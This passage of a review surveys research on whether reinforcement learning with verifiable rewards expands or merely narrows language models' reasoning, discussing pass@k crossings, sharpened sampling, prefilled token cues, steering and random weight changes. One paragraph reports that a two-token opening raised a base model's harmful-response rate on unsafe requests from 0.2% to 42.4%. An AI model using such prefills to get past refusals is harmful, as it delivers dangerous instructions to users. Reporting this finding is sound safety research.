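The trained model solves more problems than the base model when each gets only a few attempts, but the base model overtakes it at about the fourteenth. The trained model is the better choice for a single answer, though it can no longer solve half of the problems that the base model could.

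### The finding that training narrows a model's reach

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found crossing curves in real models. For mathematics, they compared the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5-Math-7B with versions trained by RLVR directly after pretraining. The six benchmarks ranged from school problems (GSM8K) to the AIME 2024 competition. The largest k was 128 on some benchmarks and 1,024 on others.

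The trained models were well ahead with one attempt per problem (k = 1), but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. The 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems in AIME 2024 at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. Yue and colleagues gave the base models no solved examples, so the results may understate what they could do.

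The trained models might have fallen behind only because their answers were less varied. To check, Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's. This helped a little, but the base model still scored higher at large k.

They also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 competition problems and tested it during training. They used GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common RLVR algorithm that reinforces answers that score above the average for a group of attempts at the same problem.

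| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On new problems, the last 300 steps added 3 points at one attempt and cost more than 4 points at 256.

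Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already reach, but narrows the range of problems it can solve. Distillation, which fine-tunes a model on solutions written by a stronger one, raised the share of problems solved at every number of samples they tested, so they think it can add new ways of reasoning.

The first half of the conclusion has better support than the second. Yue and colleagues trained the same Qwen model with six different algorithms, and all six versions scored slightly above the base model at pass@256 on MATH500, a standard set of 500 competition problems. One version, trained with Reinforce++, scored slightly above the base model on all three test sets. These differences are about a point or less, so they suggest unchanged coverage more than growth, but they are not evidence of narrowing. The claim that the base model already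 contains the trained model's chains of thought also rests partly on an analysis of only two AIME problems. Yue and colleagues also found the same crossings in code and in visual mathematics, but those experiments started from chat or reasoning models.

### Lucky guesses

Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Random guessing has about a 64% chance of being right at least once in 1,024 attempts, since 1 − 0.999¹⁰²⁴ ≈ 0.64. A model that has narrowed the answer down to a few dozen candidates needs far fewer attempts for the same chance. Some of a base model's successes over many attempts may therefore involve no valid reasoning.

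Yue and colleagues expected this objection and read some of the chains of thought. On GSM8K problems that the models solved less than 5% of the time, they found at least one valid solution by the base model for 24 of 25, and by the trained model for 23 of 25. For AIME 2024, they first removed 12 problems that looked guessable. Among the hardest of the remaining problems, they could judge six, and found a valid solution by the base model for five and by the trained model for four. So the base model's successes were not all luck, but six competition problems are too few to estimate how many were.

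Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, made this check part of the measure. Their CoT-Pass@K uses the same estimator, but c counts only correct answers that follow from correct reasoning. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, its RLVR version, and used an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model to judge each chain of thought several times.

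The base model caught up as usual on ordinary pass@k, but the trained model stayed clearly ahead on the stricter measure for AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, at every k up to 1,024. The AIME 2025 result is more convincing because the problems came out after the base model's training data ended. The two models differed little on MATH500 and another competition set, since the base model soon found valid solutions too. The trained model did not improve on Minerva.

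The result depends on the judge. If a judge accepts 2% of flawed solutions, and a model reaches the right answer by flawed reasoning 100 times, the judge will accept at least one of those solutions 87% of the time. That error would mostly help the base model, so it can't explain the gap. But Wen and colleagues also require complete reasoning, and a judge that is itself a reasoning model may hurt the base model by rejecting short solutions that a mathematician would accept. Wen and colleagues checked some of the hardest cases by hand and tried three rules for combining the judge's verdicts, which makes a large error less likely.

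They also offer a proof that rewarding correct answers favours correct reasoning. Let α be the probability that correct reasoning leads to the right answer, β the same probability for flawed reasoning, and p_c the share of attempts with correct reasoning. If α is larger than β, then the average reward of a correctly reasoned attempt exceeds the group's average by

(1 − p_c)(α − β)

so training makes such attempts more common. This explains why reasoning improves even though nobody grades it. However, since RLVR can only reinforce what the model already produces, the proof is compatible with Yue and colleagues' view.

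### Longer training

Yue and colleagues left open whether much more reinforcement learning would take a model past its base. *ProRL* (2025), from NVIDIA, argues that it does. The researchers suspected that earlier experiments had stopped too soon and covered too few kinds of task, so they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer on a wider range of problems. They reported gains that persisted at large k on some tasks. They penalised the model for moving too far from a reference copy of itself, to keep its answers varied, but replaced the copy from time to time so that the model could keep changing.

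*ProRL* started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which DeepSeek had already fine-tuned on reasoning generated by its much larger R1. The paper is therefore evidence about what RLVR adds to a small reasoning model, not a base model.

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, tested ProRL's models with far more attempts, up to 8,192 per problem in mathematics and 16,384 on some puzzles. Several of them had worked on *ProRL*, so they had no obvious reason to want to discredit it. On one graph-colouring task, the trained model solved 96% of problems at the first attempt and the starting model 12%, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On three other kinds of puzzle, the trained model was still ahead at the largest number of attempts shown. On a task that involves counting animals' legs, the trained model solved 28% of problems with one attempt and the starting model 4%,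 but with 1,024 attempts the trained model solved 30% and the starting model 40%.

Across all the benchmarks, a later version of ProRL's model solved 48 questions that the starting model never solved, and failed on 175 that the starting model had solved. Both models solved another 2,388. Some of these differences must be due to chance. If two identical models each solve a question once in 2,048 attempts on average, and each gets 2,048 attempts, there is about a 46% chance that exactly one of them will solve it. But chance alone should produce about as many gains as losses, and there were more than three times as many losses.

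Longer training enabled the model to solve some problems that the starting model could not solve in any practical number of attempts. These problems accounted for a small part of the improvement, and the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of others.

### Whether the crossings are real

Nearly everyone in this dispute had judged the crossings between pass@k curves by eye. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, points out that neighbouring points on a curve come from the same attempts, so a few unlucky problems can lower its whole right-hand side. Yang therefore counted a crossing only if the RLVR model was significantly ahead of its base model at some small k and significantly behind at some larger k. At the token limits researchers normally use, only one of nine public RLVR models met this standard. It did so only narrowly, and it failed after a correction for the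 number of tests.

Yue and colleagues had used four of the nine models, including the one that narrowly passed. The other three failed, but this is weak evidence against a crossing, because all three fell behind in the raw figures and 1,000 problems are often too few to confirm a two-point difference.

The limit on answer length can matter more than the number of problems. When a model runs out of tokens before answering, the grader marks the attempt wrong, and untrained models tend to ramble. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens, DeepScaleR, another small reasoning model, ran out in 12% of its attempts, while the model it was trained from ran out in 31%. On the same 1,000 problems, Yang found no crossing at that limit, a visible but uncertain one at 16,000 tokens, and a significant one at 32,000.

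Yang's cleanest test used 1,060 competition problems outside DeepScaleR's training data, with a limit of 32,000 tokens and 128 attempts per problem. The two trained models with 1.5 billion parameters shared one starting model, and the two with 7 billion shared another. DeepSeek had distilled both starting models from R1.

| Trained model | Lead over starting model at k = 1 | Lead at k = 128 | Significant crossing |
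|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 7.6 points | −2.0 points | Yes |
| ProRL-1.5B | 11.4 points | −2.1 points | Yes |
| AceReason-7B | 5.3 points | 0.8 points | No |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 3.7 points | −0.1 points | No |

The narrowing is real in the two smaller models, but it is small, and it may not happen in the larger ones at all.

Hard problems became easier on average, but individual problems changed much more than the averages. ProRL's starting model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. ProRL solved one of them 105 times and the other never. Each of the two smaller models lost 33 problems in this way, about 3% of the set, and without those problems the crossing disappears.

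On the lost problems, the trained models usually finished normally but repeatedly gave the same wrong answer. For nine problems that ProRL consistently failed, Yang gave it the start of a correct solution and had it continue. Even when given the first 4,096 tokens, nearly the whole solution, ProRL reached the right answer in only 17% of attempts.

GRPO could plausibly cause this. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time and GRPO samples eight attempts, there is about an 8% chance that at least one is correct. Otherwise, the model has no correct attempt at that problem to learn from, while training on other problems pushes it towards its most likely answers. If its most likely answer to this problem is wrong, the model may stop producing the rare correct one.

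Yang then trained a true base model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, in several ways and tested it with up to 4,096 attempts on 3,000 new problems. All four GRPO versions fell behind the base model at around 200 attempts. At 4,096, they had solved 10 to 17 fewer problems than the base model, a difference within the margin of error. A version fine-tuned on worked solutions solved 24 more than the base model, a significant lead. Wu and colleagues also found that fine-tuning preserved or extended coverage, while reinforcement learning often reduced it. It is less surprising for a model to gain abilities from worked solutions, because they give it outside information.

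Other papers from 2026 disagree about which change matters more. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) has some of the best evidence for expansion. It follows problems that the base model failed in all 256 attempts and finds that a fair number became solvable during training, though losses elsewhere increasingly offset these gains. Some of these apparent gains would occur without training, because a model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row, and then a 23% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 256. But the paper also restricts training to problems that the model failed in all eight attempts, and this raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks, which luck on selected problems can't easily explain.

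By contrast, *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) proposes a training method that protects problems the base model solves only occasionally, and reports that most of the method's advantage over ordinary RLVR comes from not losing them. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) argues mathematically that every gain at one attempt comes with a loss at larger k. AceReason stayed ahead at every k that Yang measured, so in that case the loss must be small or appear only after more than 128 attempts.

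Both effects could occur in the same training run. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) argues that RLVR leaves a model's internal representations largely unchanged and mostly improves its performance on easy problems. The model can learn to solve hard problems, but tends to forget easier ones in the process. Pass@k then rises on tasks where the model forgets little and falls on tasks it has trained on too much.

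This account seems the most likely. Most of the improvement on a single attempt comes from problems the starting model could already solve, and the net change in coverage is usually a few points up or down. But nearly all of these models have 32 billion parameters or fewer, and their developers used far less reinforcement learning than the leading companies do, so the results may differ for the largest systems.

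### Better answers from a base model without training

If RLVR mostly concentrates a model's probability on answers it already favours, a different way of sampling might achieve much the same without training. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried this by sampling from a sharpened version of the base model's own distribution,

p_sharp(x) ∝ p(x)^α

where x is a whole answer, p(x) is the probability the base model gives it, and α is a number greater than 1. Karan and Du used α = 4, so an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

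Lowering the temperature also favours likely text, but it sharpens the choice of each token without regard to what can follow. Suppose one opening word leads to a single answer with probability 0.4, and another leads to three answers with probability 0.2 each. With α = 2, low-temperature sampling gives the two words weights of 0.4² and 0.6², so it picks the first 31% of the time. Sharpening whole answers gives them weights of 0.4² and 3 × 0.2², which raises the first word's chance to 57%. That should help with reasoning, where a likely first step often leads to several poor continuations.

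Nobody can add up the probabilities of all possible answers, so Karan and Du use the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard statistical method that needs only the ratio between two probabilities.

1. The model writes a block of 192 tokens at low temperature.
2. The algorithm picks a random position in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything from there to the end of the block.
3. The algorithm accepts the new version with probability min(1, [p(new)^α × q(old | new)] / [p(old)^α × q(new | old)]), and otherwise keeps the old one. Here q(new | old) is the probability of proposing the new version when starting from the old one.
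4. After ten such rewrites the model adds another block, and the process repeats until the answer ends or reaches 3,072 tokens.

The q terms correct for the model proposing some texts more often than others. The algorithm never checks whether an answer is right.

Karan and Du compared this with GRPO training on mathematics problems. HumanEval has 164 programming problems, and the GPQA test has 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. The figures are the percentage of questions answered correctly, with one final answer per question.

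| Model and method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Sharpened sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| GRPO | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary sampling | 49.8 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Low temperature | 62.8 | 52.4 | 30.3 |
| Sharpened sampling | 70.6 | 62.2 | 31.8 |
| GRPO | 74.0 | 56.1 | 35.4 |

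Sharpened sampling came within 4 points of GRPO on MATH500, the task closest to GRPO's training data. It beat GRPO by 4 to 6 points on HumanEval, but with only 164 problems, that difference could be chance. The two base models have identical scores on both HumanEval and GPQA, which may be a copying error. Karan and Du also report that sharpened sampling beat GRPO by a wide margin in programming on Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, but that is a chat model, and GRPO had made it worse at programming.

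Lowering the temperature produces most of the improvement in mathematics. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it accounted for 19 of the 25 points that sharpened sampling gained on MATH500. Comparing a trained model with a base model sampled at ordinary temperature therefore overstates the effect of training.

The method generates many more tokens than ordinary sampling: about N × T / (4B) times as many for an answer of T tokens, with N rewrites per block of B tokens. For the average MATH500 answer of 679 tokens, that is 8.84 times as many. The multiplier grows with the length of the answer, so a chain of thought of 16,000 tokens would require generating more than 200 times as many tokens with the same settings. Karan and Du estimate that running the method takes about as much compute as one pass of GRPO training over a dataset of the same size, but a developer only has to train once, while the method needs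 the extra compute for every question.

For these small models and fairly short solutions, the results are good evidence that reinforcement learning mostly brought out existing ability. The base model's probabilities were enough to pick out many of the right answers. As the number of attempts on MATH500 grew, sharpened sampling also kept the base model's wide coverage, while GRPO's coverage levelled off. But sharpened sampling fails when the model gives a wrong answer a higher probability than the right one. If a wrong answer is six times as likely as the right one, raising both probabilities to the fourth power makes it 1,296 times as likely.

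### Coverage and usable ability

Pass@k measures coverage, the share of problems for which at least one attempt is correct. Grading identifies the correct attempt, but a user often can't tell which one it is. Chen and colleagues measured the difference with a version of Codex that solved 37.7% of programming problems in one attempt. With 100 attempts per problem, it produced a working program for 77.5%. When they picked the program to which the model gave the highest average probability per token, without running the tests, it worked for only 44.5% of problems.

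When users can easily check answers, a model that solves a problem at least once in many attempts is nearly as useful as one that solves it reliably. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) had a DeepSeek chat model try to fix each of a set of real software bugs 250 times. The share it fixed at least once rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250, well above the best single-attempt result at the time, 43%. A programmer with good enough tests could identify those fixes and use them.

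With photographs, however, even random guessing would eventually bring coverage close to 100%, without any knowledge of geography. A program that dropped pins at random on the world's land would need about 53,000 guesses to have an even chance of landing one within 25 km of the right place. A model that had correctly narrowed a photograph down to a region with 200 similar towns would do far better, and could reach full coverage by naming each town once. But without further evidence, its chance of choosing the right town would still be 1 in 200. Voting doesn't help if every town gets one vote, and Yi and Shan gained almost nothing from looking for a consensus among ten real guesses. To use the list of towns, an investigator would need more than the photograph, such as street-level images of all 200 towns to compare it with.

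## Small interventions that make a base model perform like a post-trained one

Sampling a base model many times can produce correct answers, but someone then has to find them among the wrong ones. Several research groups have asked whether a very small change can make a base model answer correctly the first time, as a post-trained model does. If such a change works, and it carries too little information to contain the skill, then the skill must already have been in the model.

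Suppose a tester starts every answer with the same two tokens, chosen from 20 possible pairs, and one pair raises the model's score on a mathematics test from 42% to 78%. Choosing one pair out of 20 supplies at most log₂ 20, or about 4.3, bits of information, which is less than it takes to specify a letter of the alphabet. That is too little to explain how to factor a polynomial, so the model must already have had most of what it needed.

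The argument works only if the tester uses the same opening for every problem. If the tester chose a new opening each time, two bits would be enough to convey the answer to a four-option question. The count also has to include everything that went into the intervention. If a mathematician had written the 20 openings, the openings might contain hints, although any two tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 carry at most about 33 bits. The argument doesn't show which stage of training gave the model the skill.

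### Two tokens that improve reasoning

In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) tested prefilling on the base versions of Olmo-3-7B and Qwen3-14B. Prefilling means supplying the first tokens of an answer and letting the model continue. They tried it because they had noticed that half of Olmo's correct answers to MATH-500 problems began with a full stop and a blank line, compared with 14% of its incorrect answers.

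They looked for good openings, which they call token cues, without using the correct answers:

1. They took 30 training problems and searched for the 20 openings, each one or two tokens long, that the model was most likely to write itself.
2. The model wrote 16 continuations of each opening for each problem.
3. For each opening and problem, they measured how much the final answers disagreed, using the entropy H = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a), where p(a) is the share of continuations that gave answer a.
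4. They dropped any opening that made the model fail to give an answer much more often than usual, and chose the one with the lowest average entropy.

Entropy is zero if all 16 answers are the same and one bit if they split evenly between two answers. The method relies on wrong answers tending to vary while right answers match. A model can also repeat the same wrong answer, so Wang and colleagues compared the opening they chose for Olmo with 500 others. Their opening scored within 1.1 points of the best.

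The cue chosen for Olmo was a full stop, a blank line and the word "Okay". The prompt ended without a full stop, so the model usually began by adding one. The cue chosen for Qwen was "Alright" followed by a comma. The table gives the percentage of problems solved in one attempt. The reinforcement learning (RL) versions were trained directly from the base models.

| Test | Olmo, no cue | Olmo, cue | Olmo, RL | Qwen, no cue | Qwen, cue | Qwen, RL |
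|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 42.2 | 77.9 | 75.0 | 72.2 | 86.6 | 86.8 |
| GSM8K | 45.1 | 85.9 | 60.5 | 84.4 | 94.7 | 94.5 |
| AMC 23 | 30.9 | 59.5 | 66.2 | 46.1 | 72.1 | 71.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 12.0 | 23.3 | 35.2 | 10.1 | 30.0 | 26.6 |
| HumanEval (code) | 50.2 | 69.8 | 68.5 | 86.3 | 82.6 | 88.7 |

On MATH-500, the cue closed essentially the whole gap for both models. Without the cue, Olmo solved 94% of these problems at least once in 16 attempts, so the cue mainly made it reliable at problems it could already solve sometimes. On code, the cue helped Olmo but slightly hurt Qwen.

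The choice of opening words matters, even though the words look uninformative. Wang and colleagues tried ten random openings on Olmo, and it scored between 27% and 47%. They also ran an optimiser that had access to the correct answers and used another language model to generate better openings. It produced "Let's analyze the problem carefully", which raised Olmo's score to 67%, compared with 78% for "Okay".

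### Checking whether longer answers explain the gain

The cue also lengthened Olmo's answers from an average of about 4,800 tokens to 6,700. The extra length might explain the improvement, because a model that writes more has more chances to work through a problem and catch mistakes.

Wang and colleagues tested this in two ways. They first found that some other openings made Olmo write about twice as much as the reasoning cue did, but score lower than it did with no cue. They then cut off all the answers at the same length and graded them again. The answers with the cue did better at every limit from 1,000 tokens upwards.

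Choosing the most common of several answers generated without the cue could also match the accuracy of a single answer with it, but for Olmo this took nine answers and 6.7 times as many tokens.

### What reinforcement learning changed

If a two-token opening cue works as well as reinforcement learning, perhaps the training mostly teaches the model to begin with that cue. Wang and colleagues gave the base and RL models the same preceding text and compared their next-token probabilities. The models differed most at the first two positions and largely agreed after that. Reinforcement learning raised the probability of the cue from 0.14 to 0.65 in Olmo and from 0.04 to 0.58 in Qwen.

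They then had one Olmo model write the opening and the other continue it.

| Opening written by | Continued by | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Base model | 41.7% |
| Base model | RL model | 43.7% |
| RL model | RL model | 75.1% |
| RL model | Base model | 77.7% |

The last row is strong evidence that the base model could already do the reasoning, because it needed only the start of the RL model's answer. The second row is harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues defined the opening as everything up to the first blank line, plus two more tokens. A base model often writes a final answer on the first line, in which case the RL model may have had little chance to correct it.

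Wang and colleagues adjusted a single weight matrix in the last layer of each base model until the model produced the cue by itself 95% of the time. Accuracy was then nearly as high as with the prefilled cue, and the models' predictions on ordinary web text barely changed.

The effect of reinforcement learning could also depend heavily on the prompt. After Wang and colleagues trained the 32-billion-parameter Olmo base model with RLVR, it scored 89.7% on MATH-500 with its training prompt but only 54.3% with a different one. Adding a cue to the second prompt raised the score to 92.4%. Apparently, much of what the model had learned was to start its answers in a certain way after a certain prompt.

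### Turning "chicken" into a cue for reasoning

"Okay" probably works because of what usually follows it in the training data. Olmo's mid-training data contain many synthetic reasoning traces (machine-written texts that work through problems at length), and 83% of them begin with "Okay". But this correlation doesn't prove that the traces gave the word its effect.

Wang and colleagues therefore repeated part of the mid-training on edited data. They trained Olmo's last pretraining checkpoint on three versions of the same 10 billion tokens. The first was unedited. In the second, they replaced "okay" with "chicken" everywhere. In the third, they made the same replacement and also changed the label "Question:" to "Okay," in many short question-and-answer texts. The table shows the resulting scores on MATH-500.

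| Training data | No cue | "Okay" | "Chicken" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 13.8% | 31.9% | 2.4% |
| "Okay" replaced by "chicken" | 23.3% | 38.3% | 37.2% |
| "Question:" also replaced by "Okay," | 26.7% | 0.2% | 40.1% |

When an answer began with "Chicken", the model trained on unedited data responded to a factorisation problem by inventing a puzzle about chicken nuggets. After the first edit, the model continued "Chicken, so I need to factor the expression" and solved the problem. After the second edit, when the answer began with "Okay", the model wrote an unrelated question instead of solving the one in the prompt. It still used "chicken" to mean the bird and the food elsewhere.

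"Okay" kept its effect after the first edit removed it from the mid-training data, possibly because it already improved accuracy before mid-training. But the edited model almost never produced the word on its own, as its probability as part of the opening fell from 0.15 to about 5 in 10 million. An ability can therefore remain just as easy to bring out even when it becomes much less likely to appear in ordinary use.

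The same thing happened when Wang and colleagues trained on the edited version of all 100 billion mid-training tokens. The model scored 76.9% with "Chicken", compared with 18.2% for the unedited checkpoint. A similar edit to the data for a smaller run made the instruction "Think duck duck goose" about as effective as "Think step by step". The effect of these instructions may depend less on their meaning than on the kind of text that followed them in training.

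Openings also affect which requests a base model refuses. In a standard test, Olmo gave harmful responses to 0.2% of unsafe requests with the full stop and blank line before "Okay", and to 42.4% with "Okay" and a comma on the same line as the prompt. The first opening led the model to consider the request before answering, while the second could lead it straight into giving instructions.

### Examples, steering, fine-tuning and random changes

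Other light interventions supply more information than a choice among 20 openings, and they don't all start from a base model.

| Intervention | Starting models | What the tester supplies | How much of the gap it closes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilled cue | Olmo-3-7B base | One of 20 openings | All of the gap to the RL version on MATH-500, about half on AIME 2024 |
| Examples in the prompt | Mistral-7B and Llama-2-70B base | Instructions and as few as three examples | All of it, on the quality of chat responses |
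| Steering | Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 base | 5 to 15 directions, and a reasoning model that decides when to use them | 76% for RL models, roughly a tenth for distilled ones |
| Fine-tuning on few examples | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 1,000 worked solutions | Unclear, because the starting model is a chat model |
| Random weight changes | Mostly chat models up to 8B | A choice of 50 changes out of 5,000 | Most or all of the gap to RL versions, with a vote among 50 answers |

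*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) tested a prompt called URIAL, which combines instructions with a few fixed examples of good responses. With this prompt, the base versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-2-70B did better than versions with supervised fine-tuning or RLHF. This result supports the superficial alignment hypothesis for the quality of conversation, but it provides little evidence about difficult reasoning. A few examples contain far more information than a two-token cue, though surely not enough to teach a model the facts in its answers.

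In mathematics, examples seem to work less well. Olmo-3-7B scored 38.8% on MATH-500 in Wang and colleagues' tests with four solved problems in the prompt. Adding the cue after these problems raised the score to 67.5%. The solved problems had short solutions, which may have shortened the model's own reasoning.

#### Steering a base model with a reasoning model

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, changed a base model's activations as it generated text. They first sorted the sentences in a reasoning model's chains of thought into 5 to 15 kinds, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. For each kind, they trained a direction to add to the base model's activations so that it would produce that kind of sentence.

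The two models then worked together. When they agreed on the next token, the software used it. When they disagreed, the reasoning model's activations determined which direction to apply, and the base model wrote the next token under its influence. A small extra network set the strength. Venhoff and colleagues measured

share recovered = (steered score − base score) / (reasoning model's score − base score)

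on two sets of competition problems and on GSM8K. Four of the reasoning models came from reinforcement learning alone, and steering recovered 76% of their gains on average. Four others came from distillation, and for these the paper reports about 11%. (The paper's own table gives an average of only 8.5% for those four, and 11% if one includes a ninth model that had both kinds of training.)

The base model Qwen2.5-32B scored about 61% on MATH-500 without steering. Steering it with the RL model's directions raised this to 82%, while the distilled model's directions raised it to only 66%. The RL model itself scored 96%, and the distilled model scored 97.5%. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has, while distillation also teaches new ones. They acknowledge that their method might be worse at finding the right directions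 for distilled models.

They also use a version of the information argument. In the RL pairs, they steered only about 5 to 12% of the tokens, with a handful of directions, and they argue that this is too little information to supply the answers. But the reasoning model processes every problem and determines which tokens are steered. Suppose it steers 40 tokens of a 500-token answer, with ten possible directions each time. The directions could carry 133 bits and the choice of positions about another 200, while an AIME answer takes only 10.

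The reasoning model may be helping the base model by intervening where it detects a mistake. This is a more realistic worry than the base model decoding answers from the pattern of steering, which it has probably not learned to do. In Venhoff and colleagues' experiments, the full method recovered about 77% of the gap. Steering at random positions recovered 28% for the largest RL model and made the 1.5-billion-parameter one slightly worse. Steering in random directions made both worse. The directions evidently bring out something useful, but the reasoning model's choice of where to steer accounts for a large part of the gain.

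#### Fine-tuning on a thousand solutions

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 questions with written-out reasoning, chosen for difficulty, variety and quality. The model beat OpenAI's o1-preview on competition mathematics by up to 27%. They also controlled how long it reasoned by adding the word "Wait" when it was about to stop too soon, which raised its AIME 2024 score from 50% to 57%.

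*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) takes the s1 result as evidence that reasoning is "latent in pretrained weights". *LIMO* (2025) also tries to get strong reasoning from a small set of examples. The claim that reasoning is latent needs more support than the s1 result provides. The s1 model started as a chat model, so its fine-tuning built on earlier post-training. If each of its thousand example solutions ran to 5,000 tokens, the model would also have read five million tokens of worked reasoning, which is easily enough to contain useful methods. And o1-preview is an unrelated model, so beating it doesn't show what share of a gap the fine-tuning closed.

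#### Random changes to the weights

Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, made random changes to a model's weights and kept the ones that happened to help. They measured how common helpful changes were with

δ(m) = P[s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m]

where θ stands for the original weights, ε is random noise, s is the score on a task and m is the required improvement. In small models such changes are rare, but they become more common as models grow. On GSM8K, none of the changes they tried left the smallest Qwen2.5 chat model doing as well as before or better, while 64% did so for the 32-billion-parameter model.

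A training method based on this makes 5,000 randomly changed versions of the model, tests each on 200 problems and lets the best 50 vote on every new answer. The random changes have nothing to do with mathematics, so the only information about the task comes from the choice of those 50 versions, which takes about 400 bits to specify. With the same amount of training compute, the method mostly matched or beat standard reinforcement learning.

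That comparison favours the random method, which uses 50 answers per question while the RL models usually gave one. Voting also helps the RL models. On Countdown, a number puzzle, Gan and Isola's method reached 70% in a run with 2,000 changes to Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, while versions of the model trained in standard ways reached about 79% with voting. Most of the models tested were chat models, but the method also substantially improved the Olmo-3-7B base model.

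Much of the improvement came from formatting. On GSM8K, the method corrected the format of the answer for 19.0% of the questions and the answer itself for 12.3%. The formatting corrections only show that the original model failed to present its answers properly.

Later work casts doubt on the idea that the random changes create specialised models. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) leaves the weights unchanged and adds a fixed random bias to the scores the model gives to possible next tokens. Selecting the best of these versions and combining their answers by vote also brings large improvements. This weakens Gan and Isola's explanation but supports the view that the skill was already present, since random output biases contain no mathematics either.

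Random changes can fail to bring out an ability even when the model has it. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) repeated the search with 300 random changes per model. It found versions of 12 of the 18 models that kept their advantage on new GSM8K questions, but found none in any model for three other behaviours that only a narrow range of weights produces.

A targeted search can need to adjust very few parameters. Gan and Isola cite work by Morris and colleagues, who trained models on mathematical reasoning by updating only 13 parameters. At 16 bits each, these hold 208 bits, although how they connect to the rest of the network also matters.

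### How far the results extend

The experiments with token cues leave little doubt that Olmo-3-7B could already solve most MATH-500 problems before reinforcement learning. The experiments are weaker evidence that it learned this from ordinary web text, because it had already seen many examples of long reasoning during mid-training. With "Okay" as the cue, the model scored 32% after 10 billion tokens of mid-training and 75% after 100 billion. The difference doesn't measure the effect of the data alone, because the shorter run ended before the learning rate had come down much, which would have lowered its score. Still, mid-training probably improved the model's reasoning as well as linking it to the word "Okay".

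A small amount of such data can be enough to create a cue. Wang and colleagues ran their own version of the last training stage of SmolLM3-3B, an open model from Hugging Face, with reasoning traces making up 0.55% of the tokens. Changing "Okay" to "Chicken" in those traces raised the score with the "Chicken" cue from 1.1% to 11.7%. When the traces made up 10% of the tokens, the same edit raised it from 1.4% to 25.8%.

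Cues and steering did little for some other models. Wang and colleagues found no effective cue for Llama-3.1-8B, which stayed at or below 2% on MATH-500 with every opening they tried. Giving it solved examples raised the score to 19%, and adding cues lowered it again. In Venhoff and colleagues' test, steering recovered only about 1% of the gap between this base model and its distilled version, which scored 94%. Distillation may have taught the model much of its reasoning, though a better method might still elicit that reasoning from the base model. Qwen2.5-Math-7B already wrote proper solutions, so its selected cue added only 2 or 3 points.

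How successful a cue appears also depends heavily on which post-trained model it is compared with. With the cue, Olmo scored 78%, slightly above the 75% of a version trained only with reinforcement learning. After the full post-training recipe, Olmo-3-7B-Instruct scored 92.1% on the same test and Olmo-3-7B-Think scored 96.5%. The cue closed about two-thirds of the gap between the base model and Think. Some of the remaining third could come from better formatting or prompts, but Think had also learned from a huge set of worked solutions, which could have taught it new methods.

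Nearly all these tests used models with 32 billion parameters or fewer, and most of the problems came from school or competition mathematics. Such problems are common in training data and have short answers that a program can check. The results may not carry over to tasks like running a long experiment, where a model has to respond to surprises and no standard opening can prompt it to write a familiar kind of text.

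Average scores can also hide failures on the hardest problems. Steering recovered 88% and 94% of the gap on GSM8K for the two largest RL models, but only 50% to 60% on MATH-500. Olmo's cue fell further behind reinforcement learning on AIME 2024 than on easier tests, and a difference remained even with 16 attempts per problem, when the base model with the cue solved 57% of the problems and the RL version solved 69%. With only 30 problems, each figure has an uncertainty of about 8 points, so the result can't settle whether reinforcement learning enabled Olmo to solve problems the base model couldn't.

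## Training experiments in which the earlier data are known

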